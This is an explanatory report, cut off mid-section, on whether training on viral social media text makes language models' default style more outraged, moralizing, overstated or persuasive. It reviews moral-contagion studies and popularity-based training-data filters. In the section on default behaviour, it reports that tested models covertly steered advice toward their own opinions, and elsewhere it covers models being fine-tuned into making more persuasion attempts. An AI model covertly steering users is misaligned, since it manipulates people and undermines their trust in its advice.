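# Does training on viral text teach language models outrage, moralizing and persuasive overstatement?

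## What the question asks and how text shapes a model

A language model is a computer program that learns to write by imitating a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Some of that text is viral, meaning that people shared, liked or answered it far more than comparable text. Viral posts tend to contain more moral-emotional language, which is words such as "shame" or "evil" that express both a moral judgement and an emotion. A model might learn the style of these posts along with their content, and so express more outrage, moralize more, exaggerate more or try more often to persuade its users. These are four different changes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

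An event from April 2017 illustrates the difference. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues summarize it in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*: "A United Airlines passenger was forcibly removed from an overbooked plane." Footage of the injured passenger went viral. They quote one of the tweets that followed, with some words edited to protect its writer's privacy: "I'm in total disgust and madness because of what #united did. Totally Unacceptable." The summary states what happened without judging it. The tweet condemns United, but a reader who had missed the news could not tell from it what United had done.

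### Outrage, moralizing, overstatement and persuasion

Moral outrage is anger or disgust at a perceived moral violation, usually with blame or a call for punishment. Brady and colleagues had annotators label 26,000 tweets for outrage. A tweet counted if its writer reacted to a perceived violation of personal morals with feelings such as anger, disgust or contempt, and blamed someone, held them responsible or wanted to punish them. The United tweet meets this definition, but a tweet that expressed only sorrow for the passenger would be negative without being outrage. When the researchers ran two classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) over the tweets, one for outrage and one for negative sentiment, the two agreed in only 29% of cases. They limit their conclusions to outrage expressed in text because they could not measure the emotion itself. Used this way, the term can apply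 to language models without any assumption about whether they feel anything.

Moralizing means treating a question as one of right and wrong, or lecturing the reader, when nobody asked for either. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, lists it as a fault when "the person hasn't asked for ethical guidance". A user who asks whether United acted wrongly wants a moral answer. But if the user asks about compensation rules for overbooked flights and gets a paragraph on corporate greed, that paragraph is moralizing, even if its tone is calm.

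Overstatement is a claim stronger, broader or more certain than its evidence allows. The United tweet contains little overstatement because it claims so little, but saying "airlines injure passengers every day" on the basis of one video would be overstatement. Outrage over a true report need not involve any. In two experiments reported in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) varied truth and outrage separately, showing participants true and false headlines that were likely to provoke either much outrage or little. Overstatement can also be unemotional, as when a writer says "studies prove" about something that one small study suggests.

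A persuasion attempt is text that argues for a position in order to change the reader's mind, whether or not it succeeds. The tweet is not a persuasion attempt because it doesn't argue for a position. A measured case for boycotting the airline would be a persuasion attempt without outrage.

A persuasion attempt is distinct from a persuasive effect, which is the measured change in people's opinions relative to a control group. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, count an attempt whenever a model advocates a position, gives one-sided arguments or uses rhetorical techniques to influence belief, whatever the user ends up believing. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) likewise defines persuasive language as a style of writing, independent of its success. Researchers can score attempts from the text alone,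 without settling whether models have intentions, but they need human participants to measure effects. A training experiment that finds more attempts therefore doesn't show that the model influences people more. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 participants and found that the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's messages did not consistently predict whether the manipulation succeeded.

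Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, not by giving them reasons they can inspect. Writers disagree about whether it is a kind of persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses "persuasion" to cover both manipulation and rational argument, and Akbulut and colleagues follow that usage. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving reasons and contrasts it with manipulation. The dispute is mostly about terminology, but it affects whether a score labelled "persuasion" includes manipulation. Emotional tone does not determine whether a text is manipulative. Angry prose about a real injustice can be honest persuasion, while a calm paragraph with a deliberately invented statistic is manipulation. Anthropic permits its models to appeal to emotions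 when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses.

### What next-token training copies

Language models learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

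The sum is over all the tokens of the training text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for that token adds 0.69 to the loss, a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and a probability of 1 adds nothing.

The formula is the same whether the next word is part of a date or an insult. Suppose that after a certain opening, 30% of the texts in the training data continue with "disgraceful" and 70% with "regrettable". A model that gives "disgraceful" the probability p has an average loss at that point of −0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.3, where the loss is 0.61. It rises to 0.76 at p = 0.1 and to 0.69 at p = 0.5. Training therefore penalizes both too little and too much indignation relative to the proportion in the data. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright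 and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training text and the model, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In the ideal case, the model writes what the people who wrote its training text wrote, in the same styles and proportions.

The loss is calculated from tokens and doesn't include engagement (the likes, shares, replies and similar reactions to a post). If each appears once in the training data, a post with a million likes has the same weight as an ignored post of the same length. Viral text gains influence through the loss only by taking up a larger share of the data, either because someone selected text by popularity or because it was copied and quoted many times.

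A user never sees the overall proportions, however, because the prompt changes them. Kang and colleagues describe a model fresh from next-token training as a mixture of speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the context so far, and z is the writer's unstated condition, such as mood, beliefs and goals. The context suggests who is writing, and the continuation follows that writer's habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outraged posters make up 5% of the writers in the data and are forty times as likely as everyone else to open in capitals with a hashtag. By Bayes' rule, such an opening raises the probability of an outraged writer from 5% to about 68%. A request for a soup recipe would lower it to nearly zero. A model can therefore learn a style that appears only after prompts that make such a writer likely, and a test made up of polite questions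 would miss it.

Training on viral text might change two terms in the same formula. A change in p(u | c, z) could make a model better at writing outraged posts when the context asks for one, which is a gain in capability. A change in p(z | c) could make it lean toward the outraged writer when the context is neutral. That would change its default style, the way it writes when nobody has specified a style. The worry about viral text concerns default style, so a model's ability to write a furious tweet on request is not evidence that the worry is justified.

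How a model can argue when instructed differs in practice from what it does by default. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. All six could argue either side on request at close to full strength, with almost no trace of their own position. When asked for advice, models covertly steered it toward their own opinions. Persuasion scores often don't separate ability from default behavior. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models and found that the rankings agreed only weakly. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. The rankings disagreed partly because models refused some tasks, mostly manipulative ones, and the researchers suggest that such scores combine a model's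 ability to persuade with its willingness to do so.

### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably behave as an assistant. Continual pretraining is further next-token training of an existing model on new text. Researchers can use it to train a model on posts they choose without building one from scratch. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) reports continual pretraining on popular posts from Twitter/X.

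Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, often prompts paired with example answers. It usually keeps the next-token loss and applies it to the answers. Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning and usually reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. When human raters give the scores, their approval becomes a direct part of the objective, so a model can learn to please an audience even if its pretraining data contained no viral text.

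It is uncertain how much of a style from pretraining survives all this. Kang and colleagues compared seven open models before and after post-training, which taught them to follow instructions, using five collections of conversations, one of them from Reddit. Human replies were about as predictable to the base models as their own output. After post-training, the models' own output was very predictable to them and human text much less so. The researchers attribute this to post-training giving a model one consistent voice, largely independent of context. If so, an outraged register from the training data might disappear from ordinary use. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) offers a less reassuring hypothesis, that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of the many speakers in the pretraining data and that its values come from those fragments. Both ideas could be true, since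 a uniform voice can still have an inherited tone. The comparison by Kang and colleagues cannot show whether outrage persists, because it measures only how closely models match human text in general.

### The causal chain

For viral text to make assistants more outraged, and for this to matter to anyone, five things have to be true.

1. Viral text is richer in outrage than comparable text that did not spread. Researchers can test this by counting reactions to large numbers of posts, and by asking participants in experiments which posts they would share.
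2. Such text reaches training data in quantity. Here the evidence is documentary: published datasets, the rules by which their makers selected text, and whatever developers disclose about their sources.
3. Training on it changes the model's default style, beyond its ability to imitate the style on request. This takes a controlled training experiment, in which two copies of one model train on equal amounts of viral and ordinary text and then answer the same neutral prompts. A measurable difference in how they argue or judge is called rhetorical drift.
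4. The change survives post-training. The direct test is to put both copies through identical post-training and compare them again.
5. The change affects readers. Only trials that assign people at random to different versions of a model, or to a control group, can establish that.

The same chain applies to moralizing, overstatement and persuasion attempts, with the relevant outcome substituted at each step. The chain can hold for one of these outcomes but not another.

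The first claim requires only a correlation between outrage and popularity. If popular posts contain more outrage, a collection of training data selected by popularity will too, whatever made the posts popular. Social scientists want to know whether outrage causes sharing, which is why McLoughlin and colleagues paired data from Facebook and Twitter with experiments.

Audits of released models, which give finished assistants the same prompts and score the replies, are harder to interpret. They measure the behavior users encounter, but post-training may have introduced the moralizing or removed outrage learned earlier. Persuasion trials have a similar limit, because a model can change people's minds even if its persuasiveness doesn't come from viral text.

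The third point is the weakest. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that trains a model on viral text and then measures outrage or moralizing in its writing. The available evidence comes from related experiments that used other training texts or measured other outcomes, and its relevance depends on how closely those experiments resemble the missing one.

### The statistics

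An incidence rate ratio is one expected count divided by another. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites a finding that each moral-emotional word raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%, which is a ratio of 1.2 per word, so two such words multiply the expected retweets by 1.44. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples, so a g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. A percentage-point effect is the difference between two percentages. In one of the experiments by Chang and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the rate of persuasion attempts on conspiracy topics from 23% to 59%, an increase of 36 percentage points, though the new rate was more than two and a half times the old one. In a dose-response pattern, the outcome grows as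 the exposure does, for example if a model's outputs expressed steadily more outrage as the share of viral text in its training mix rose.

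## Studies of what people share online

*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) found that each moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 20% more retweets. The researchers collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted words from two existing dictionaries, one of moral words and one of emotional words. They classed the 159 words that appeared in both dictionaries, such as "hate", as moral-emotional. Another 329 words appeared only in the moral dictionary (such as "duty") and 819 only in the emotional one (such as "fear"). A regression predicted each tweet's retweets from its count of each kind of word, adjusting for the author's number of followers, whether the account was verified, and whether the tweet had links or media attached.

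Each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 19% more retweets on gun control, 17% more on same-sex marriage and 24% more on climate change. Each purely moral word was associated with little change, with 2% fewer retweets on gun control, 1% fewer on same-sex marriage and 4% more on climate change. Each purely emotional word was associated with no difference on gun control, but with 15% more retweets on same-sex marriage and 8% more on climate change.

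Moral-emotional language is broader than outrage because it includes praise. The researchers analyzed positive and negative words separately and found that the pattern depended on the topic. In tweets about climate change, each negative moral-emotional word was associated with 31% more retweets, while positive ones had no reliable effect. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative word with 13% fewer. The researchers collected the same-sex marriage tweets when most posts on the subject were favorable, often with the hashtag #lovewins. Popular tweets from that collection would contain more moral celebration and less condemnation than a random sample, so a model trained on them might learn to moralize but would learn little outrage.

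Brady and colleagues also estimated each user's political leaning from the accounts they followed, and counted retweets inside and outside the poster's own camp. The ratio per moral-emotional word was 34% higher inside the camp for climate change and 20% higher for gun control, though the gun control result was barely significant. They found no significant difference for same-sex marriage. A high retweet count on these subjects can therefore mean that a post appealed strongly to one side but not much to the other.

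### A critique and a replication

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the 2017 results from the original data and applied the same word lists to six other collections of tweets. For comparison, they invented a deliberately absurd theory, "XYZ contagion", that tweets spread because they contain the letters x, y and z. The table gives their results with each count as the only predictor. An asterisk marks ratios that do not differ significantly from 1.

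| Collection | Tweets | Ratio per moral-emotional word | Ratio per letter x, y or z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.40 | 1.12 |
| 2016 US election (only tweets with over 1,000 retweets) | 8,233 | 1.02* | 1.01 |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | 0.81* | 1.00* |
| Women's March | 3,778 | 0.90* | 0.89 |

Moral-emotional words predicted wider sharing in two of the six collections. The three letters did so in four, and were the better predictor in five. Burton and colleagues then ran dozens of defensible versions of the analysis on the three largest collections, changing the control variables and including or excluding the most retweeted messages. Depending on those choices, the effect of moral-emotional words was positive, negative or absent. Burton and colleagues, like the 2017 paper, call the extra spread of moral-emotional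 messages "moral contagion". They accept that it may well exist, but object to inferring it from large observational datasets alone.

This is a serious objection to a causal claim, but a dataset selected by popularity depends only on the raw correlation, with no adjustment for how many followers each author had. For the COVID-19 tweets, the ratio for moral-emotional words was 1.15 in a model that included all three kinds of word, and it fell to 1.01 once Burton and colleagues added the 2017 controls. The first figure is better for predicting what a popularity filter would collect, although a psychologist should prefer the second.

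The inconsistency between topics is harder to dismiss. On #MeToo the raw ratio is below 1, so selecting popular tweets would have reduced the moral-emotional language in that collection.

Brady, Rathje and colleagues replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025). They repeated the 2017 analysis on 849,266 new messages, using a preregistered plan, and found a ratio of 1.15. They also pooled all the available data, 4,821,006 observations from 27 studies by five independent laboratories, and estimated a ratio of 1.13 per word (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.20). Two of the original authors, Brady and Van Bavel, took part in the replication. Preregistration limited the team's freedom to pick a favorable analysis, but Burton and colleagues had already argued that committing to one analysis doesn't show that other reasonable ones would give the same result.

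The association holds on average but is smaller than the first study suggested. The confidence interval is for the average across studies, so results for a single topic can fall well outside it, as those for #MeToo and the Mueller report do.

Some of the disagreement may come from the word lists, which are crude. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge the moral content of tweets in nine collections, three from the 2017 study and six from the critique. Moral content predicted significantly more retweets in seven of them. For #MeToo, the ratio was 0.91 with a dictionary and 1.92 with the language model. These ratios are not comparable with 1.13, because they concern the moral content of a whole tweet and not the number of moral-emotional words in it. The work is unfinished, and the language model matched human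 judgements of whether a tweet was moral only 72% of the time. Still, the results suggest that word counts can miss moral language that people notice and share.

### How much richer would a popular dataset be?

A ratio of 1.13 sounds like a large advantage, but its effect on a whole dataset is modest. Suppose that the number of moral-emotional words in a post, k, follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of rare, independent events) with a mean of 0.5. Suppose also that each word multiplies a post's expected shares by 1.13. If a dataset includes every post once for each time someone shared it, then a post with k such words gets a weight proportional to 1.13 to the power k, and the new distribution is

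P(k) ∝ (0.5^k / k!) × 1.13^k = 0.565^k / k!

This is again a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 0.5 × 1.13 = 0.565. The proportion of posts with at least one moral-emotional word rises from 39% to 43%. Posts with three or more rise from 1.4% to 2.0% of the total, which is an increase of over a third, but they remain rare. Next-token training copies proportions, so a model could learn this difference, but the difference is small. Using the two ends of the confidence interval instead of 1.13 gives a mean of 0.53 or 0.60.

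The result depends on the assumptions, and real posts probably violate the first one. People who use one moral-emotional word are likely to use several, so some posts contain many and most contain none. If the variance of the number of these words per post is twice its mean (a negative binomial distribution with the same mean of 0.5), weighting by shares raises the mean to 0.65. The ratio per word is the same, but the mean rises by 30% because posts with many of these words receive the largest weights.

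Selecting only extreme hits changes the figure again. Share counts are very uneven. In an example from Burton and colleagues, the typical tweet has no retweets and one has 100,000. A common model for such data is a power law, in which the chance that a post gets more than n shares is (m/n)^α, for n larger than some minimum m. If each moral-emotional word raises m by 13%, posts above a high threshold contain an average of 0.5 × 1.13^α such words. This is 0.60 with α = 1.5 and 0.72 with α = 3, because a small advantage matters more when huge hits are rarer.

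The same model helps explain a puzzling row in the table. Among election tweets that all had more than 1,000 retweets, moral-emotional words barely predicted retweet counts. A power law predicts this even if the words helped those tweets pass 1,000, because m cancels out of the probabilities once a post is above the threshold. The result therefore leaves open whether hits are richer in moral-emotional language than ordinary tweets. Fame and luck may also matter so much at the top that wording counts for less there than the model assumes.

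Topic also affects how much moral-emotional language viral posts contain. The studies of Twitter compare posts about the same political subject, whereas a general collection of popular posts also includes subjects such as recipes and football. Suppose that 20% of posts are political and average one moral-emotional word each, while the rest average 0.1, and that posts with more of these words are shared more within both groups. The overall mean is 0.28 words per post. Weighting by shares raises it to 0.45 if political posts get twice as many shares as the others, but lowers it to 0.23 if they get half as many. A developer who collects only viral political posts gets a lot of moral-emotional language mostly because of the subject, and ordinary political posts would contain nearly as much.

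### Why moral-emotional posts spread

A correlation between words and shares has several possible causes. A mass shooting makes people write angrily and also share news about guns. Some communities both write in moral terms and retweet each other a lot. Platforms also decide which posts users see. The arithmetic above holds whatever the cause, but the cause affects how well it applies to other datasets. Popular text should be richer in these words on most platforms and in most years if the words themselves make people share, but the correlation may be absent from the next dataset if it comes from one event or one ranking system.

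Brady and Van Bavel (2025) ran experiments on people's intentions to share political messages and conclude that moral-emotional language plays a causal role. These intentions may differ from what people actually share online. Strong partisans were more inclined to share moral-emotional messages. Other people saw those who shared them as more committed to their side, but also as less open-minded and less worth talking to. This is consistent with the explanation in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* that people share moral-emotional posts partly to affirm their membership of a group.

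Popularity may also cause outrage. According to PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study*, Curtis Puryear and colleagues found that heavily shared tweets about climate change, immigration and COVID-19 attracted more angry replies. They then ran experiments on nearly 1,500 people, varying how widely shared a tweet appeared to be. A training dataset that includes replies to viral posts could therefore contain a good deal of outrage even if the posts themselves were calm.

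Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured how Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, changed what users saw. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24). Ratings by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, showed differences in the same direction.

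A post's share count therefore partly reflects how often the platform displayed it. Someone who selects training data by engagement inherits some of the ranking algorithm's choices without seeing the algorithm. We can't tell from the audit how much of the correlation between moral-emotional words and retweets comes from ranking, because Milli and colleagues compared what users would see, not posts with many shares against posts with few.

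Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. The researchers also built a third timeline from the tweets users said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, though possibly more content that agreed with the reader's own views. Popularity is evidently a poor measure of what readers value, and a dataset chosen by asking them might have a different tone from one chosen by counting clicks.

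Feedback also changes what people write. Brady and colleagues' 2021 study, the source of the definition of outrage used here, followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets. Users whose outrage earned likes and retweets tended to express more outrage later. Two experiments in simulated Twitter environments, with 240 participants in total, gave the same result. Yale Alumni Magazine reported that users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, responded less to the feedback. People also adopt the level of outrage they see around them, which the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* describes as norm learning.

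If likes have taught people to write indignantly, their indignation will also appear in posts that nobody shares. A comparison of viral and ordinary posts on one platform could therefore find little difference in anger, even if both are angrier than they would have been without likes. A model trained on a random sample of posts from that platform would still pick up some of the effect of engagement.

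### Evidence from video, Facebook and petitions

Twitter is only one platform, and most of the studies above concern political arguments in English. In *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, Park, Bin and colleagues (2026) studied 397,897 videos that 7 Korean and 16 American news channels posted on YouTube in 2024. They trained classifiers to estimate from each video's title and thumbnail whether it condemned other people's morality, praised others, showed others' suffering or was neutral. Such condemnation is close to moral outrage as this report defines it.

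Only condemnation predicted more likes and comments as well as more views. The ratios for views, likes and comments were 1.04, 1.16 and 1.73 in Korea, and 1.94, 2.28 and 3.04 in the United States. The United States ratios are much larger than 1.13, but all of these ratios compare a video the classifier was certain was condemning with one it was certain was not, so they are upper bounds and do not measure the effect of a single word. Praise was associated with fewer views and comments in both countries.

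The increase from views to comments means that the choice of which reaction to count matters when selecting text by engagement. The classifiers labeled about 26% of the American videos as mainly condemning. In a rough calculation that treats each video as either fully condemning or not at all, and the videos as otherwise equal, weighting by views raises that share to 40% and weighting by comments raises it to 51%. A text dataset would probably capture less condemnation than this, because some of it was in the pictures. A classifier that used only the titles classified about half of the English-language videos correctly, compared with 80% for the one that also used the thumbnails.

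In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the persuasion strategies in 226,775 Brazilian videos about climate change. Moral appeals, which invoke ethical responsibility, had the strongest positive association with likes, but it amounted to only about 2.1% more likes after adjusting for views. Logical appeals and appeals to authority, the two most common strategies, were associated with less engagement. These results varied by source. Emotional appeals did not help research institutes, while logical and statistical appeals did better on national government channels. Moral appeals are closer to moralizing than to outrage, so the study is slight evidence that popular text is more moralizing too. It also suggests that popular attempts at persuasion contain fewer reasons than the average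 attempt.

Other emotions besides outrage also spread. Maryland Today's *A grin emoji for advance in predicting viral Facebook posts* reports a study of Facebook posts in which anger and contempt were associated with more sharing, as were love, admiration, wonder, pride, amusement and cuteness. Sadness was too, whereas the 2017 study of Twitter found that sad tweets spread less. A large collection of viral Facebook posts would contain many funny and cute posts as well as outraged ones, and a model trained on it might become more sentimental as easily as more indignant.

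The evidence on overstatement is thinner, and some of it suggests the opposite effect. Vijaykumar showed 203 adults a set of invented social media posts that varied in style and accuracy (*The clickbait paradox*, 2026). Participants said they were less likely to like, comment on or share posts in a clickbait style, and found them less credible. The style reduced credibility most when the posts were true. What people say they would share may differ from what they do share, so the study doesn't prove that exaggeration fails online, but it doesn't support the idea that exaggeration succeeds.

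Content that provokes outrage may also be less accurate, even if readers dislike obvious exaggeration. *Misinformation thrives on outrage study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that McLoughlin and colleagues found that sources of misinformation provoked more outrage than credible news did, which made their content more likely to spread. *Moral anger overrides credibility and accelerates the spread of misinformation online* (Petrova, 2026) describes newer work in which people who felt moral anger shared false information more readily and paid less attention to the credibility of its source. Selecting text that is popular because it provokes outrage could therefore let in more false claims. False claims and overstated claims overlap but are not the same, and neither line of research measured how often popular posts overstate their evidence.

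Popularity is an even worse guide to persuasion. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn't always inspire people to sign* describes a study in which outraged language helped posts about petitions go viral but did not bring the petitions more signatures. Posts that used phrases such as "we act now", words about a shared identity or expressions of care spread no further than others, but their petitions gained more signatures. A model trained on the most shared of these posts would mostly have missed the ones that moved people to sign.

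## How much popularity-selected text reaches training data

OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on WebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had voted for. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted pages that people had screened, but paying people to read the web would have cost too much. Instead, they collected every page linked from a Reddit post with a score ("karma") of at least 3, reasoning that other users had found such links "interesting, educational, or just funny". The links ran up to December 2017, and OpenAI removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages, according to *WebText Background*, part of the documentation for a later imitation called OpenWebText2.

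EleutherAI, an open research group, built OpenWebText2 on the same principle and included it in the Pile, a much larger public collection. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the collection's 22 sources. Popularity played a part in choosing text from at least five of them.

| Source in the Pile | How popularity entered | Share of the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (a public archive of the web) | A classifier favored pages resembling OpenWebText2 | 18.1% |
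| OpenWebText2 | Pages whose Reddit links had a total score of at least 3 | 10.0% |
| GitHub | Code projects with more than 100 stars from users | 7.6% |
| Stack Exchange | The top three answers with at least three upvotes | 5.1% |
| Hacker News | In each thread, the comments with the most replies | 0.6% |

Together these make up about 41% of the Pile, but much of that is computer code and technical answers, and little is viral text as defined here. Only the Hacker News rule favored posts that drew the most replies, and Gao and colleagues used it just to find long conversations.

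### Votes on links and viral posts

A Reddit link with three votes differs from a viral post in several ways. The model trains on the linked page, not the Reddit post. An angry headline on Reddit can win votes for a dry court ruling, but only the ruling enters the dataset. The score is also upvotes minus downvotes, so a post that splits readers evenly may miss the threshold, although it would rank very high by number of replies. Gao and colleagues also kept each URL only once, so a page with 50,000 votes had no more weight than a page with three.

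The threshold is also low. OpenWebText2 has 17.1 million documents, compared with 69.5 million in a raw version with only duplicate URLs removed. Even if the vote threshold accounted for that whole difference, it would have kept about a quarter of the documents. A filter that keeps only the top thousandth could multiply the share of one kind of page a thousandfold, but one that keeps a quarter can at most quadruple it, and only by keeping every page of that kind.

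That is an upper limit, but even a low threshold could still do harm. Under the power law used above for share counts, a fairly low threshold favors moral-emotional words as much as a high one does, though it is doubtful that the law holds for scores as small as 3.

OpenWebText2 makes up a tenth of the Pile. If its pages were as enriched in moral-emotional words as the viral posts in the earlier examples, by 13% to 44%, they would raise the average for the whole collection by roughly 1% to 4%. All of GPT-2's training text had passed the vote threshold, so it is the well-known model most likely to owe its tone to Reddit's votes, though those votes were for links.

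### Filters for quality and education

Developers now have a good reason to prefer other filters. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained otherwise identical models on different selections from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl. Their best filter was a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighboring words. They trained it to distinguish 200,000 good examples from 200,000 random web pages, then kept the 10% of documents that scored highest.

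The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers paired each forum question with its highest-scoring answer if the question had at least three comments and the answer scored at least 5.

Popularity therefore still affects this filter, but only weakly. Votes decided which answer to each question became a training example, but the classifier compared those answers with random web pages, not with unpopular answers. It therefore mostly learned what distinguishes an explanation from a shop listing or a navigation menu. If the forum's voters reward confident, simplified answers over careful ones, the filter might also favor overstatement to some degree, though nobody appears to have tested this.

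More direct measures of popularity did worse. Li and colleagues scored each model on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy. Selecting pages with the filter built on explanations and instructions gave a score of 41.0. Using OpenWebText2 as the filter's good examples gave 34.7, and using Wikipedia gave 35.7. In a smaller experiment, they selected pages by PageRank, which measures how central a site is in the web's network of links. The top fifth of pages gave 26.1, while a random sample of all pages gave 27.8. A developer who wants a capable model therefore has little reason to select web pages by popularity.

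FineWeb-Edu is selected for educational value. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a 1.3-trillion-token subset of FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens of English web text. A page counts as educational if it would help a reader learn a topic, which excludes commercial pages, entertainment and pages that exist only for navigation. The researchers trained existing models further on two stricter selections. Training on 6 billion tokens with educational scores of at least 4 worked about as well as training on 40 billion with scores of at least 3.5.

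An educational filter probably removes a lot of attention-seeking text, since celebrity gossip and angry commentary seldom teach a subject. It can therefore counteract selection for popularity. As an invented example, suppose 5% of web pages contain outraged writing. If these pages pass a popularity filter 1.5 times as often as other pages, their share rises to 7.3%. If they then pass an educational filter only a fifth as often, their share falls to 1.6%, well below the original 5%. An educational filter would be less effective against well-informed polemics, which can teach a great deal while condemning people throughout.

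Toxicity filters usually look for slurs, insults, threats or obscenity, but outrage can be expressed without them. The tweet about United Airlines contains no swear word and would probably pass. Not all developers use a toxicity filter. Li and colleagues blocked some malicious web addresses but gave sensitive content no special treatment. They also tried asking a language model whether each page was useful and free from harmful content, but models trained on the pages selected this way scored lower than models trained on the simple classifier's selections.

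Removing duplicates also reduces the amount of viral text, which would otherwise appear more often because people copy it. Gao and colleagues found that 28% of the documents in OpenWebText2 and 26% of those from Common Crawl were near-duplicates, and removed them. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates separately within each of 96 snapshots of the web, because removing them across snapshots made the data worse. A rant that a hundred sites copy in one month may therefore appear only once in that snapshot, while a page that stays online for years can appear in many snapshots. Quotations usually remain in the data under either method, because the articles around them differ.

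### Audits of tone

To find out whether these filters make training data calmer, researchers could count instances of moral outrage, moral-emotional language, clickbait and propaganda in pretraining datasets. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an audit that measures any of these.

The closest study is *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), which compares the training data of BERT, an influential language model from 2018, with BabyLM, a much smaller collection for training small models. For each emotion, the researchers counted the words that a dictionary links to it and divided by the number of eligible words. The balance between emotions was similar in the two collections. BabyLM was more emotional overall, especially in joy and surprise, and a separate sentiment classifier rated it less neutral. The count covers anger but not moral judgement or blame, so it provides little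 evidence about outrage.

Gao and colleagues ran an automatic profanity checker over the English sentences in each part of the Pile. Most parts contained a smaller percentage of profane words than the Common Crawl pages did. They warn that this is only a rough proxy because whether a word is profane depends on context. They also measured the sentiment of words near terms for gender, religion and race, which is useful for studying bias but not for finding condemnation or moralizing.

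Researchers already have the computing power and word lists to measure moral-emotional language in training data. *Data Caricatures* (2025) scanned 12 open pretraining datasets, more than 16 terabytes of compressed records, for African American Language using 20 parallel processes on ordinary processors. *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026) applied the moral-emotional word list from Brady and colleagues' 2017 study to transcripts of 695,464 segments of American television news. At least one word from the list appeared in 61.0% of CNN's segments and 64.9% of Fox News's. The same program could run on a training dataset.

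Such an audit would have to count how many of these words appear per thousand, because a long document almost always contains at least one. It would also have to compare the text before and after each filter, since a single figure for the finished dataset can't show which step changed the tone. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable collection of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, would be a good place to start. The paper suggests using it to study how anger, fear and moral outrage in headlines relate to an article's spread.

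### Posts from Reddit, X, Facebook and Instagram

Everything so far concerns web pages in public datasets. Social media companies also hold posts and their likes, shares and replies, and some of these companies train models.

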